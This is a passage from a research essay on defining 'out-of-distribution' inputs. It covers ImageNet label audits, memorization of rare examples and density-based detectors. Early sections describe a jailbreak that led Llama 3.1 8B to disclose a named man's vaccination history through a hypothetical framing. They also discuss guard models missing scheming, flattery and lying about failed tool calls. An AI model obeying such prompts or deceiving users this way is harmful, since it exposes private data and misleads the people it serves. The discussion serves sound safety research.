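Hofmann and colleagues recount an earlier finding that models fine-tuned to summarize BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". CNN articles resemble the web text used in pretraining, but they were outside the fine-tuning data. Hofmann and colleagues therefore count BBC articles as in-distribution and CNN articles as out-of-distribution. In some experiments, they also use C4, a large web crawl, as a source of example outliers, although developers pretrain language models on this kind of text.

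The same split may help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. One prompt that worked on Llama 3.1 8B was a request for a named man's vaccination history, set in a "hypothetical universe" with open medical records and including a claim that he had consented. Vaccines, consent and hypothetical worlds are common subjects in web text. Suresh and colleagues suggest that such prompts are in-distribution for the pretrained model but perhaps under-represented in its safety training.

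Maxime Riché gives this case its own category in *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*. He suggests that when an input is outside the fine-tuning distribution but inside the pretraining one, the model stops using the rules it learned in fine-tuning and falls back on those from pretraining. If he is right, the model will probably understand a request that is ID for pretraining and answer it fluently, but it may not refuse when the same request is OOD for safety training.

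Suresh and colleagues offer some evidence from Llama's internal features. They picked the 100 features most strongly correlated with jailbreak success. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these, compared with 5.3 for failed ones. The gap partly reflects how they chose the features, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall, as typos had. This is consistent with Riché's account, although it doesn't show which stage of training the prompts were missing from.

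Pooling all the stages into one training distribution would not help, because it would hide gaps in safety training. Suppose pretraining uses a billion documents and safety training uses 85,000 conversations. The conversations make up less than 0.01% of the pool, so its density is almost entirely that of the pretraining data. A request that is common on the web but absent from safety training would count as ID, even though that absence matters for refusals.

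Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, instead explicitly choose one stage. They study guard models, which flag unsafe conversations. Existing guard models were trained on such large safety datasets that finding failures new to them would be a separate research project. Feng and colleagues therefore trained guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 labelled conversations, along with general instruction-following examples. They excluded seven kinds of failure from this training data, including extreme flattery, scheming, and lying about software tools.

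For each kind, they named the property that made it new, such as an assistant deceiving a user about a failed function call (a request to another program). They had a language model check samples of the training and test data for that property. It usually flagged less than 1% of the training conversations, and they attributed most of those flags to the model's mistakes.

They acknowledge that some of these failures are not new relative to the pretraining data, but argue that guard models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from post-training, the stages after pretraining. With the threshold set to raise few false alarms on ordinary safe conversations, guard models caught an average of 39% of the failures, and adding two OOD detectors raised this to 45%. This fits their argument, since pretraining evidently wasn't enough for the guard models to catch most of the failures. But it doesn't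 prove that the models missed the failures because they were new. Some, such as subtly controlling remarks, might be hard to catch even with examples in the training set.

The test sets also differ in which part of the conversation is new. In some, the prompts are unlike anything in the training set. In others, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the assistant's last reply is unusual. Another set contains 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Their content is ordinary but their language makes them OOD, so a detector should flag them even though they pose no danger. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add such harmless cases to the training data, which would mean the cases were no longer OOD.

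### How far, and in which respect

If an input can be new in its language but not its content, a yes-or-no label leaves out the most important information, which is how the input differs from the training data. Seth Herd, who spent about two decades in a laboratory that modelled the brain with neural networks, makes this argument in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026). He imagines the training data as an island and gives the example of a fork-recognition network whose training set includes forks with three and five tines, photographed from various angles and in different lighting.

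- Known forks from held-out angles are on the island.
- A new fork of similar design is near the shore.
- A fork with four tines is in a lake. Training data surround it, but none of them share its number of tines.
- A fork with two or six tines is in a bay. It is familiar in material, shape and lighting, but its number of tines is outside the range in the training set.
- A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out to sea.

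Every fork after the first group is OOD in the usual sense, but we would expect very different results from them. The four-tined fork is like the point 5 in the earlier two-cluster example, inside the convex hull but with almost no data nearby. Riché calls a similar case "inner OOD", where each feature has a familiar value but the combination is new. He expects a model to respond by blending what it does in the nearest familiar cases. When a feature takes an extreme value, he expects the model to keep behaving as it did at the edge of its training data.

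Herd is concerned with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He places most current tests of models near the edge of the training data, and places training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour extends to running the world far beyond that edge. He proposes training on a wider range of decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, and on more varied contexts for each decision. This would shrink the gaps within the training data and extend its outer edge.

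He also sees that it could backfire if developers train a model to say it has one goal while the rest of its training rewards another, because a capable model might eventually work out that the statement was false. More examples don't settle every case, because someone has to decide whether a two-tined object is a fork before labelling it. In Herd's alignment version of this problem, a model notices that humans are only a small fraction of the beings it could help or harm.

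Herd describes the fork example as a loose analogy. It works well because anyone can see that the number of tines is the feature to vary. But nobody has a complete list of the features that matter for a chatbot's decisions, so it is harder to say where the lakes are.

### Does naming a reference rescue the concept?

The best reply to the sceptics is that the line has always depended on which data an input is compared with, which stage of training those data come from, and which feature is compared, so researchers should specify all three. Yang and colleagues already require researchers to define the distribution according to the application. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that using the term vaguely is risky, since people may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when their progress is limited to certain cases. They distinguish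 four kinds of OOD data and offer a template for stating which shifts a study covers.

Shaheen and Mendelson want a single-purpose language model to reject requests outside its purpose, so they define in-distribution by a specified set of in-scope texts instead of the web-scale training data. Their detector uses sparse autoencoders to find the ten most active features at each layer of Google's Gemma 2 models. It learns from the in-scope texts which features tend to follow which from layer to layer, and gives unusual sequences a high out-of-distribution score.

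Naming the set did not remove all the hard cases. When business news was in scope and science and technology news was OOD, the OOD articles that looked most familiar were mainly financial stories about technology companies, such as one headed "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales". When business news was OOD instead, the most familiar-looking business articles were often about software and telecoms. The detector was arguably right about many of these articles, despite their section labels in the dataset.

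In a similar case from Hofmann and colleagues' translation tests, their detector accepted 95% of one set of news sentences labelled OOD, the same share as for ID sentences.

A named in-distribution set can also be broad. Shaheen and Mendelson tested a collection with 150 kinds of in-scope request, from banking questions to mechanical instructions. Their method's AUROC was 0.739 with the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.95 or more on two narrower collections. They conclude that boundaries stop being well defined inside the model when categories are much finer than the features. That may be too strong, because a method that compares the model with a version fine-tuned on in-scope text reached 0.866 on the same task. Their features had therefore missed some of the available information.

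A more serious difficulty is that a long enough list of features will make almost any input OOD in some respect. Suppose 1% of ordinary inputs count as unusual on each feature, and the features are independent. With ten features, about 10% of ordinary inputs are unusual on at least one. With 100 features, 63% are, and with 500, over 99%. After a failure, it is therefore nearly always possible to find a feature on which the input was unusual. Blaming the failure on that feature is justified only if someone named it beforehand, as Feng and colleagues did, or can show that inputs unusual in that way fail more often.

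On this reply, the sceptics are partly right. It gives no single line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data for a web-trained model, and calling an input "out-of-distribution for GPT-4o" without further detail tells a reader very little. But the original theory doesn't require a line around everything a model has seen. A hospital can take last year's X-rays as its reference, hold some back at random, and use them to estimate a model's error rate on X-rays from the same process. It can do this whatever else was in the pretraining data, provided the model hasn't trained on the X-rays held back.

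The same applies to safety claims. An auditor can check the claim "The safety data contain no failed function calls" before release. If a developer says after a failure only that the conversation was out-of-distribution, nobody can check that without knowing which data and which feature the developer meant.

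## Are rare and ambiguous training examples out-of-distribution?

Someone who names a reference dataset still has to decide what to do with the odd items in it. ImageNet has many, of at least four kinds that people often treat as one. The examples here come from two audits of its labels, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

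- A rare item resembles few other training items. One picture in the "cucumber" class shows a cucumber made of wool.
- An ambiguous item has several defensible labels. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, all of which are ImageNet classes.
- A mislabelled item belongs to a different class from the one on its label. A picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge.
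- An off-task item belongs to none of the classes. Most of the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret", a wild American species, show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own.

The definitions classify these four images differently.

| Image and its ImageNet label | By source | By class | By density | By model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woollen cucumber, "cucumber" | ID | ID | Probably OOD | OOD if the model gets it wrong |
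| Crowded desk, "computer mouse" | ID | ID | Probably ID | ID if the model names any of the objects |
| Suspension bridge, "pier" | ID | ID | Probably ID | ID if the model names the bridge |
| Domestic ferret, "black-footed ferret" | ID | OOD | ID | OOD, since no class is correct |

All four are ID by source because the process that built ImageNet produced them. They are also ID if the named reference is "ImageNet images". A narrower reference, such as "correctly labelled ImageNet images", would exclude the bridge and the ferret.

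The ferret images show that off-task images needn't be rare. An expert who worked with Kisel and colleagues found domestic ferrets in 80% of the "black-footed ferret" images in ImageNet's validation set, and the right species in only one image out of 50. The class boundary also depends on how one reads the label. ImageNet's full name for the class is "black-footed ferret, ferret, Mustela nigripes". Bitterwolf and colleagues read "orangutan" in its ordinary sense when they cleaned their test set, and the same approach would make a domestic ferret in-distribution.

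An image can be both mislabelled and ambiguous to most viewers. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph of a sidewinder, a North American snake, labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two species look almost identical to non-experts, and the annotators confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

### How common these images are

Most of the evidence concerns ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as test data. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected suggested labels for each image from six image classifiers. They kept the original label if all six classifiers agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, they asked five people to judge every suggestion. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and they discarded the 3,163 images left without a label. About 29% of the re-annotated images, or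 roughly 14% of the whole validation set, showed several objects or belonged to a class with a synonym, such as "laptop" and "notebook".

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators and relabelled the set from scratch. They found that 33.3% of the images show more than one ImageNet class and about 12% have a wrong label. Their counts imply that the 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. Only 57% show a single ImageNet class and have the right label for it.

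Four earlier audits put the share of images with several classes between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original plan of labelling every visible object. They gave up that plan because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The share of ambiguous images therefore depends partly on the instructions. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier audits and found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one audit, but the audits agreed on the labels for only 33% of the full set.

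The frequency of such images in the training set is harder to estimate. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) argues that systematic faults in the validation images must also be present in the training images, because ImageNet's makers used the same procedure for both. That is true of some faults. Kisel and colleagues used an open version of CLIP to sort the training images labelled "tiger cat", and it classified nearly a quarter of them as tigers. But the two sets differ in other ways. The "canoe" class consists mostly of canoes in the training set and entirely of kayaks in the validation set, and 34 of the 50 validation images of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. The percentages from the audits are therefore only a rough guide to the training set. Web crawls are probably worse, because people confirmed each ImageNet label but nobody checked LAION-5B's captions.

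Rare images are even harder to count, because someone has to decide which images resemble each other. Volkov and colleagues marked toys, drawings and other imitations of real objects, which they place in the long tail (the many kinds of example that each occur rarely). Of the 31,448 single-class images, 410 had only this mark. All ten models they tested were less accurate on these images than on single-class images overall, by 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points. But the most accurate model, EVA-02, got 87% of them right. By the model-relative definition, most of these images are ID for EVA-02, even if they have few neighbours.

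### Learning from a single example

Rare examples can together make up a large part of a dataset, even though each kind may matter little alone. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asked what a learning algorithm should do with a kind of example that appears only once in its training data. In his model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in foliage. The algorithm can't reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

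Suppose a training set has a million images. One-tenth of the underlying distribution consists of 100,000 kinds of image that each account for one image in a million. Another tenth consists of 10 million kinds that each account for one in 100 million. On average, about 37,000 of the one-in-a-million kinds and 99,000 of the one-in-100-million kinds will appear exactly once in the training set. Memorizing the labels of these 136,000 images helps an algorithm label about 3.8% of future images. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the 37,000 more common kinds, but the algorithm can't distinguish them from the rarer kinds because it has only one example of each.

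Feldman calls the useful kinds "atypical" and the much rarer ones "outliers", and concludes that a near-optimal algorithm has to memorize both. The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. The algorithm can infer the right label for a mislabelled image from its neighbours if many of them are correctly labelled, but if the image is the only one of its kind, its own label is the best evidence available.

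Feldman measures the memorization of training example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

In his numerical example, 50,000 kinds follow a Zipf distribution, so the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the algorithm is trained on 50,000 examples. About 17% of these are the only one of their kind. An algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the lowest possible.

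The argument also shows that the density definition is hard to apply. In the million-image example, if all kinds take up equal volume, a threshold that keeps 95% of the distribution should accept every one-in-a-million kind and reject only some of the rarer ones. But a detector has to estimate density from the training set, where a one-in-a-million kind and a rarer one can each appear as a single isolated point, so it can't tell from the data which of these images the definition accepts.

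Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Retraining a network without each image in turn would take far too long, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. They then compared the accuracy of the networks trained with and without each image.

About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more, meaning the model was at least 30 percentage points less likely to label the image correctly when it was left out of training. These images were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and labelling errors. Removing all of them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The difference is small, but it suggests that images a data cleaner might throw out are at least as useful for training as ordinary ones.

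Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs involving 1,462 test images, and for 1,298 of those test images only one training image had an effect that large. In most pairs the images looked alike. A single training image can therefore change how well a network handles a test image, even though it changes the share of training data nearby by less than one in a million. This supports counting nearby training images instead of measuring their share of the data, as Kazanskii and Kasianov did when they accepted predictions with just one close training image.

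*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later work found similar effects in language tasks, but cautions that some of the theoretical settings may not carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

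In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) used five other methods to rank examples from well-represented to outlying in four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The methods worked independently but produced highly correlated rankings, so typicality seems to be measurable. Combining the rankings also separated memorized exceptions from "uncommon submodes" of the data, which a single ranking would put together at the outlying end. But like density, the rankings have no natural cut-off.

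### Ambiguous images and uncertain classifiers

A network that has memorized the label of one picture of a woollen cucumber may be confident about that picture but unsure about another one like it. Tests of how detectors treat odd images therefore mostly use images of the same kind that the network has not trained on.

Li and colleagues ran such a test on ambiguous ImageNet images, using labels from Beyer and colleagues to find those with more than one valid label. Detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty separated these images from ImageNet-OOD, the set of unfamiliar classes that keeps style nearly constant, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Yang and colleagues had measured an average of about 0.80 for ordinary ImageNet images against the same OOD set, using maximum softmax probability, though on a different selection of networks.

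When a photo shows several objects, a classifier splits its probability among several good answers, as it does with similar breeds of terrier. On a photo of a crowded desk, for example, its highest probability might be only 0.30, for "computer mouse", which gives an OOD score of 0.70. Spreading probability over the visible objects is sensible here, because ImageNet's makers found pictures by searching for class names, and the label often reflects the search term more than the picture. Li and colleagues distinguish this label uncertainty, about which class is correct, from OOD uncertainty, about whether the image came from the training distribution.

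In their view, images with several valid labels are "clearly ID" because they come from the distribution on which the model trained, so the detector is wrong to confuse them with unfamiliar classes. Someone who prefers the density or model-relative definition could reply that the detector may be right if such images are sparse in the training data or the model can't handle them. But the evidence suggests that neither is true of most images with several objects. In the audit by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02 gave a valid label for 91.1% of images with several classes and 91.5% of images with one. Images with several classes are easier to label correctly, since any of several answers counts, but the result gives no sign that the model can't handle them. They aren't obviously sparse either. According to Beyer and colleagues, more than three-quarters of the "desktop computer" images also show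 a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. The softmax score doesn't measure density in any case. Most of these images are therefore probably ID under every definition, and the detector is wrong.

The reply is stronger for pictures in which nobody can identify the subject. The expert who checked the "mink" class could not identify 30% of the animals, because they were too distant, blurred or hidden. A system might reasonably refuse to label such a picture because it contains too little information, but the same is true of many blurred photographs of common animals.

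### Networks that learn the wrong labels

Mislabelled images create a different problem, because a network can learn the mistakes. On single-class images whose original label was right, EVA-02 was 97% accurate. Where Volkov and colleagues had changed the label, it gave the new one only 36% of the time. Some of these images are difficult, but the audit's figures also imply that EVA-02 gave the original, wrong label to at least a third of all images with a wrong label and a valid alternative. It had learned to predict how such pictures are labelled in ImageNet, because training on samples from P(x, y) rewards that.

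Beyer and colleagues found a similar effect for crowded images. A model that picked at random among the valid labels for "desktop computer" images would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two strong classifiers matched it 71% of the time. The classifiers had evidently learned some of the patterns in how the images were labelled.

The model-relative definition can give absurd results if the official labels decide what a model handles correctly. Kisel and colleagues report that 797 ImageNet validation images are pixel-for-pixel copies of training images but have different labels. A network that has memorized the training label for one of these images will be marked wrong on the validation copy, so Averly and Chao's rule would make that copy OOD for the network, even though the network trained on the same image. The definition needs correct labels, and for about one in eight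 ImageNet validation images, these have to come from a source other than the official labels.

### Mistakes that look like foreign images

Wrong labels also affect detectors. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 classifiers on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on clothing pictures from shopping websites. For 324 of them, between 9% and 40% of the training labels were wrong. Some were real human errors, and the researchers added the others. They then applied 20 detectors to each classifier, using seven OOD datasets.

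They measured how well each detector distinguished OOD images from correctly classified ID images and, separately, from misclassified ones. On the misclassified images, maximum softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 0.5. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 0.6 or more, and none of the others exceeded 0.55. Across all the detectors, AUROC on misclassified images had little or no relation to the classifier's accuracy.

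The usual AUROC can hide this weakness. If a is the classifier's accuracy on ID images, then

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct ID vs OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified ID vs OOD).

Suppose a detector separates OOD images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 0.50. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the overall AUROC is 0.93. If it is 60% accurate, the overall AUROC falls to 0.77, although the detector is no worse on either group. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer misclassified images for the detector to confuse with OOD ones, which helps explain why earlier researchers found that detection improves with accuracy.

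Misclassified images of this sort are functionally OOD, meaning that they belong with the training data but the detector treats them like OOD inputs. An AUROC of 0.5 on them is a serious failure under the source definition, but not under Averly and Chao's rule, because a good detector should reject both these images and OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether anyone wants to exclude ID mistakes from detection. That depends on what a user will do with a flagged image, so it can't be determined from the experiment.

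### Rare classes

A more direct test of rarity is to train a classifier on many examples of some classes and few of others. *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) appears to be the first work to compare detectors on such training sets. It reports that the detectors performed poorly, and that combining them with standard methods for learning rare classes did not solve the problem.

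Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, trained classifiers on uneven samples of ImageNet. With the most uneven sample, maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 0.60 on the four OOD collections that Huang and Li assembled. Its FPR95 was 95%, the same as random guessing.

Jiang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the OOD score, which in this example is one minus the highest class probability. Suppose 90% of a classifier's training images show cats and 10% show ferrets. If a picture contains no evidence for either class, the classifier can do no better than use the class frequencies, so it gives "cat" 0.90 and "ferret" 0.10, and the OOD score is only 0.10. If a photograph of a ferret has features nine times as common among ferrets as among cats, that evidence exactly cancels the difference in frequency.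 The classifier then gives each class 0.50, and the OOD score is 0.50, so the detector ranks the ferret as more likely to be OOD than the picture with no evidence.

One correction is to subtract each class's training frequency from its probability before taking the maximum. The meaningless picture then gets 0 and the ferret gets 0.40, so the ferret now looks more familiar. In the ImageNet experiment, this subtraction raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability only from 0.600 to 0.607. A related correction gives more weight to images whose probabilities differ from the class frequencies. It raised the average AUROC of ODIN, Liang and colleagues' detector, from 0.607 to 0.777 and reduced its FPR95 from 96% to 73%. The network and the images were the same, so the network already contained information that the original score did not use.

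The theory behind the correction assumes that OOD images are unrelated to the ID classes. That assumption doesn't hold for images like that of the fur seal, which classifiers mistake for a sea lion.

However, a score can't recover what a network never learned. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. In a network trained from scratch on this data, the embeddings of the rare classes, such as horses, ships and trucks, overlapped heavily with those of OOD images from CIFAR-100. The overlap was smaller in a network first trained on a reduced-size version of ImageNet.

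This result is compatible with two explanations. Li and colleagues could take it as evidence that trucks were ID all along and that the first network lacked the features to recognize them. But pretraining also added new data, which may well have included many trucks, so trucks may not have been rare relative to everything the second network had seen.

This confusion causes practical problems in medicine, where a rare class may be a dangerous disease. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) write in *MARVEL* that models often misclassify rare cases as OOD and OOD cases as rare diseases, and that existing methods do not distinguish a shift in distribution from a shortage of data. Their system has three classifiers, one for common classes, one for rare classes and one that balances the two, plus a fourth component that learns to separate ID images from a collection of outliers. Compared with earlier methods,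 it reduced average FPR95 by 8.45% on images of the retina, 13.02% on skin lesions and 36.90% on tissue slides. Rare and OOD images can therefore sometimes be told apart, though the gains also depend on having suitable outliers to train on.

### Which disputes evidence can settle

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier has a class for a rare condition, and a detector flags most new pictures of that condition as out-of-distribution. The dispute over whether the detector is wrong is partly about facts that a developer can check.

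The developer can measure the classifier's accuracy on new pictures of the condition. If the classifier is usually right, the flags are false alarms under the source, class-based and model-relative definitions, and only the density definition could justify them. The developer can also try another score on the same network. If that score separates the condition from foreign images, as the corrected scores did for uneven samples of ImageNet, the network had learned the difference and the original detector did not use it. If no score works, retraining with a few more pictures of the condition may help. A sharp rise in accuracy would point to a shortage of examples. If accuracy stays low, the pictures may be ambiguous or have wrong labels, which a dermatologist could check.

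If the classifier is usually wrong about the condition, however, the pictures are ID by Li and colleagues' reasoning and OOD by Averly and Chao's rule. Further measurement won't resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same accuracy figures.

The choice of definition still affects patients. If a benchmark counts the pictures as ID, a developer can improve the detector's score by making it accept images that the classifier gets wrong. If the benchmark counts them as OOD, the developer can improve the score by refusing patients whose condition the system was built to recognize, and may never notice that the classifier needs more examples. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reported separate results for correctly classified and misclassified images, and a developer could do the same for rare conditions. The results would then show how often the system refuses patients with a rare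 condition and how many of those refusals prevented a wrong diagnosis.

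## Can density be measured well enough to fix the line?

Under the density definition, whether pictures of a rare skin condition are in-distribution depends only on the training data, so researchers should be able to determine it from a good enough estimate of p(x). They hoped to get such estimates from deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn a distribution well enough to produce new examples from it. Several kinds of generative model also compute a density, usually called the likelihood, for any input.

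Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a pair on which every definition had seemed to agree. They trained the model Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, and SVHN's photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The geometric mean of the density was therefore about 2^3,300 times higher for SVHN than for the CIFAR-10 test images, and a detector that flags low density would flag the CIFAR-10 images first.

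The same thing happened when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of generative model. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers.

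### Was the estimate wrong?

The simplest explanation is that the models had learned the wrong density. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) discuss other work that assumes no image could belong to both datasets. Under that assumption, the true CIFAR-10 density is zero at every image of a house number, so a model that gives those images a high density must be wrong. They reply that the assumption is fragile, because adding even slight random noise to the pixels makes the density positive everywhere.

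Even a perfect density estimate can assign higher density to OOD inputs than to training inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an example in which the training inputs follow N(0,1) and the OOD inputs follow a much narrower normal distribution with the same mean. If its standard deviation is 0.1, nearly all the OOD inputs lie close to 0, where the training density is highest. A detector that flags low density then has an AUROC of only 0.06, even though it uses the exact p(x).

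Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values but that the values vary less in SVHN, so they concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximation based on these averages and variances predicted a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the network's parameters. When they reduced the variance by making images from both datasets greyer, the likelihoods rose.

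The models' estimates may still have been poor. Averages and variances capture little of what makes a picture look like a horse or a truck, and Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that their models had learned mostly low-level statistics. The true density of CIFAR-10 photographs could be tiny at every picture of a house number. Poor estimation is therefore probably part of the problem, but the bell-curve example shows that better estimates would not guarantee a better detector.

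Someone who holds the density definition can accept the bell-curve result, because inputs near 0 are in-distribution by that definition wherever they came from. They would find it much harder to accept that, for a model trained on horses, a house number is more in-distribution than a photograph of a horse.

### High density where there are almost no samples

A second explanation is that the densest region of a distribution may contain almost none of its samples. For example, if a point's 100 coordinates are independent draws from N(0,1), the density is highest at the origin and falls as exp(−r²/2) with distance r. But the squared distance from the origin is a sum of 100 squares that each average 1, so a typical sample is about √100 = 10 away, and about 95% of samples are between 8.6 and 11.4 away.

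The density at a distance of 10 from the origin is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak. But a sample has only about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of falling within 5 of the origin, because there is so much more volume further out. A density threshold that keeps 95% of the distribution accepts everything within about 11.2 of the origin, including the origin. The images of a single colour may be a real example of this, since they had the highest likelihood but look nothing like the training photographs.

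One remedy is to ask whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. An input belongs to the typical set if

|log p(x) − average log density of the samples| ≤ ε,

where someone has to choose the tolerance ε. In the example, the log density at the origin is 50 above the average, while samples usually come within about 14 of it. The origin therefore fails the test because its density is too high. House numbers could fail for the same reason.

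The remedy works for some pairs of datasets. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, list results from earlier work with CIFAR-10 as ID. On SVHN, the likelihood of one diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.091, while a typicality test had 0.870. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like those in CIFAR-10, the typicality test reached only 0.548.

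*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to several summary statistics at once. The method computes the statistics for each training image, estimates how common each value is, and flags new images whose values are rare. In the results that Barkley and colleagues list, this raised the AUROC to 0.955 on SVHN but only to 0.571 on CIFAR-100.

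However, someone has to choose which statistics to test. Morningstar and colleagues show that in 100 dimensions the origin's distance of 0 is unusual, but its first coordinate, also 0, is ordinary. Li and colleagues likewise see no obvious reason to judge typicality by distance rather than by, say, the average of the coordinates. A point whose 100 coordinates all equal 1 is exactly 10 from the origin, about the typical distance, so a distance test accepts it. A test on the average rejects it, because its average of 1 is ten standard deviations from the expected 0. That same test accepts the origin, which the distance test rejects.

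It is unclear whether the origin should count as OOD. Two random samples are usually about 14 apart, so the origin is closer to most samples than they are to each other, and a simple nearest-neighbour detector would accept it. Requiring that enough of the training data resemble a point is different from requiring that the training process would produce something like it, and in high dimensions a point can meet one requirement and fail the other.

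### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic problem, which would remain with perfect estimates and in a single dimension. Density is the amount of probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when one measures the same inputs on a different scale. If a reversible function f turns each input x into z = f(x), the new density is

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|,

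where f′(x) is the rate at which z changes with x. The density rises where f squeezes inputs together and falls where f spreads them apart. With several dimensions, the change in volume takes the place of f′(x).

In the earlier two-cluster example, the centre of the small cluster, at 8, was OOD because its density of about 0.0004 was far below the 95% threshold of 0.0575. If we shrink the axis a thousandfold between 5 and 11 and leave the rest alone, that stretch holds the same inputs in a length of 0.006 instead of 6. The density at the centre of the small cluster rises to 0.4, while the threshold rises only to about 0.058. The centre is now well above the threshold, so it counts as in-distribution, even though the examples are the same.

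Replacing each value with its percentile also makes the density useless. The percentiles of any continuous distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every input has the same density and no threshold separates them. Typicality fails too, because every input has exactly the average log density. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the inputs. Requiring the data to follow a standard bell curve in the new coordinates doesn't help, because with two or more dimensions a further change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two chosen points and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

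They conclude that a sound method should give the same result in any coordinates, at least with unlimited data, because changing coordinates reversibly neither adds nor removes information. Image classification meets this standard in principle, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when saved in another file format.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but they point out that the usual coordinates are arbitrary too. Pixel values depend on the camera's settings, how software resized the picture, and how manufacturers tuned film and sensors. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. White stands out to the eye, but the dark grey has the lowest density. This example is weaker than the mathematical argument, because the dark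 grey really is the rarest colour.

Text has a similar problem, even though a language model gives each passage a probability and not a density, because that probability depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Li and colleagues describe a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, and the breeds within each half are equally common, each dog breed has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and each cat breed 1 in 20. A model that distinguishes breeds therefore rates every dog as 100 times less likely than every cat, while a model that distinguishes only species rates them as equally likely. Le Lan and Dinh make a similar point about language, where the result can depend on how software splits text into tokens.

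Density is still meaningful, but the density of the training data at x is only defined once the coordinates are specified. Steinwart and colleagues had already addressed this by defining h(x) relative to a reference distribution μ. Shrinking the axis around the small cluster raises the densities of both the training data and μ there a thousandfold, so their ratio stays the same. A density definition therefore needs either a chosen representation or a chosen reference, and a reason for the choice.

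### Comparing two densities

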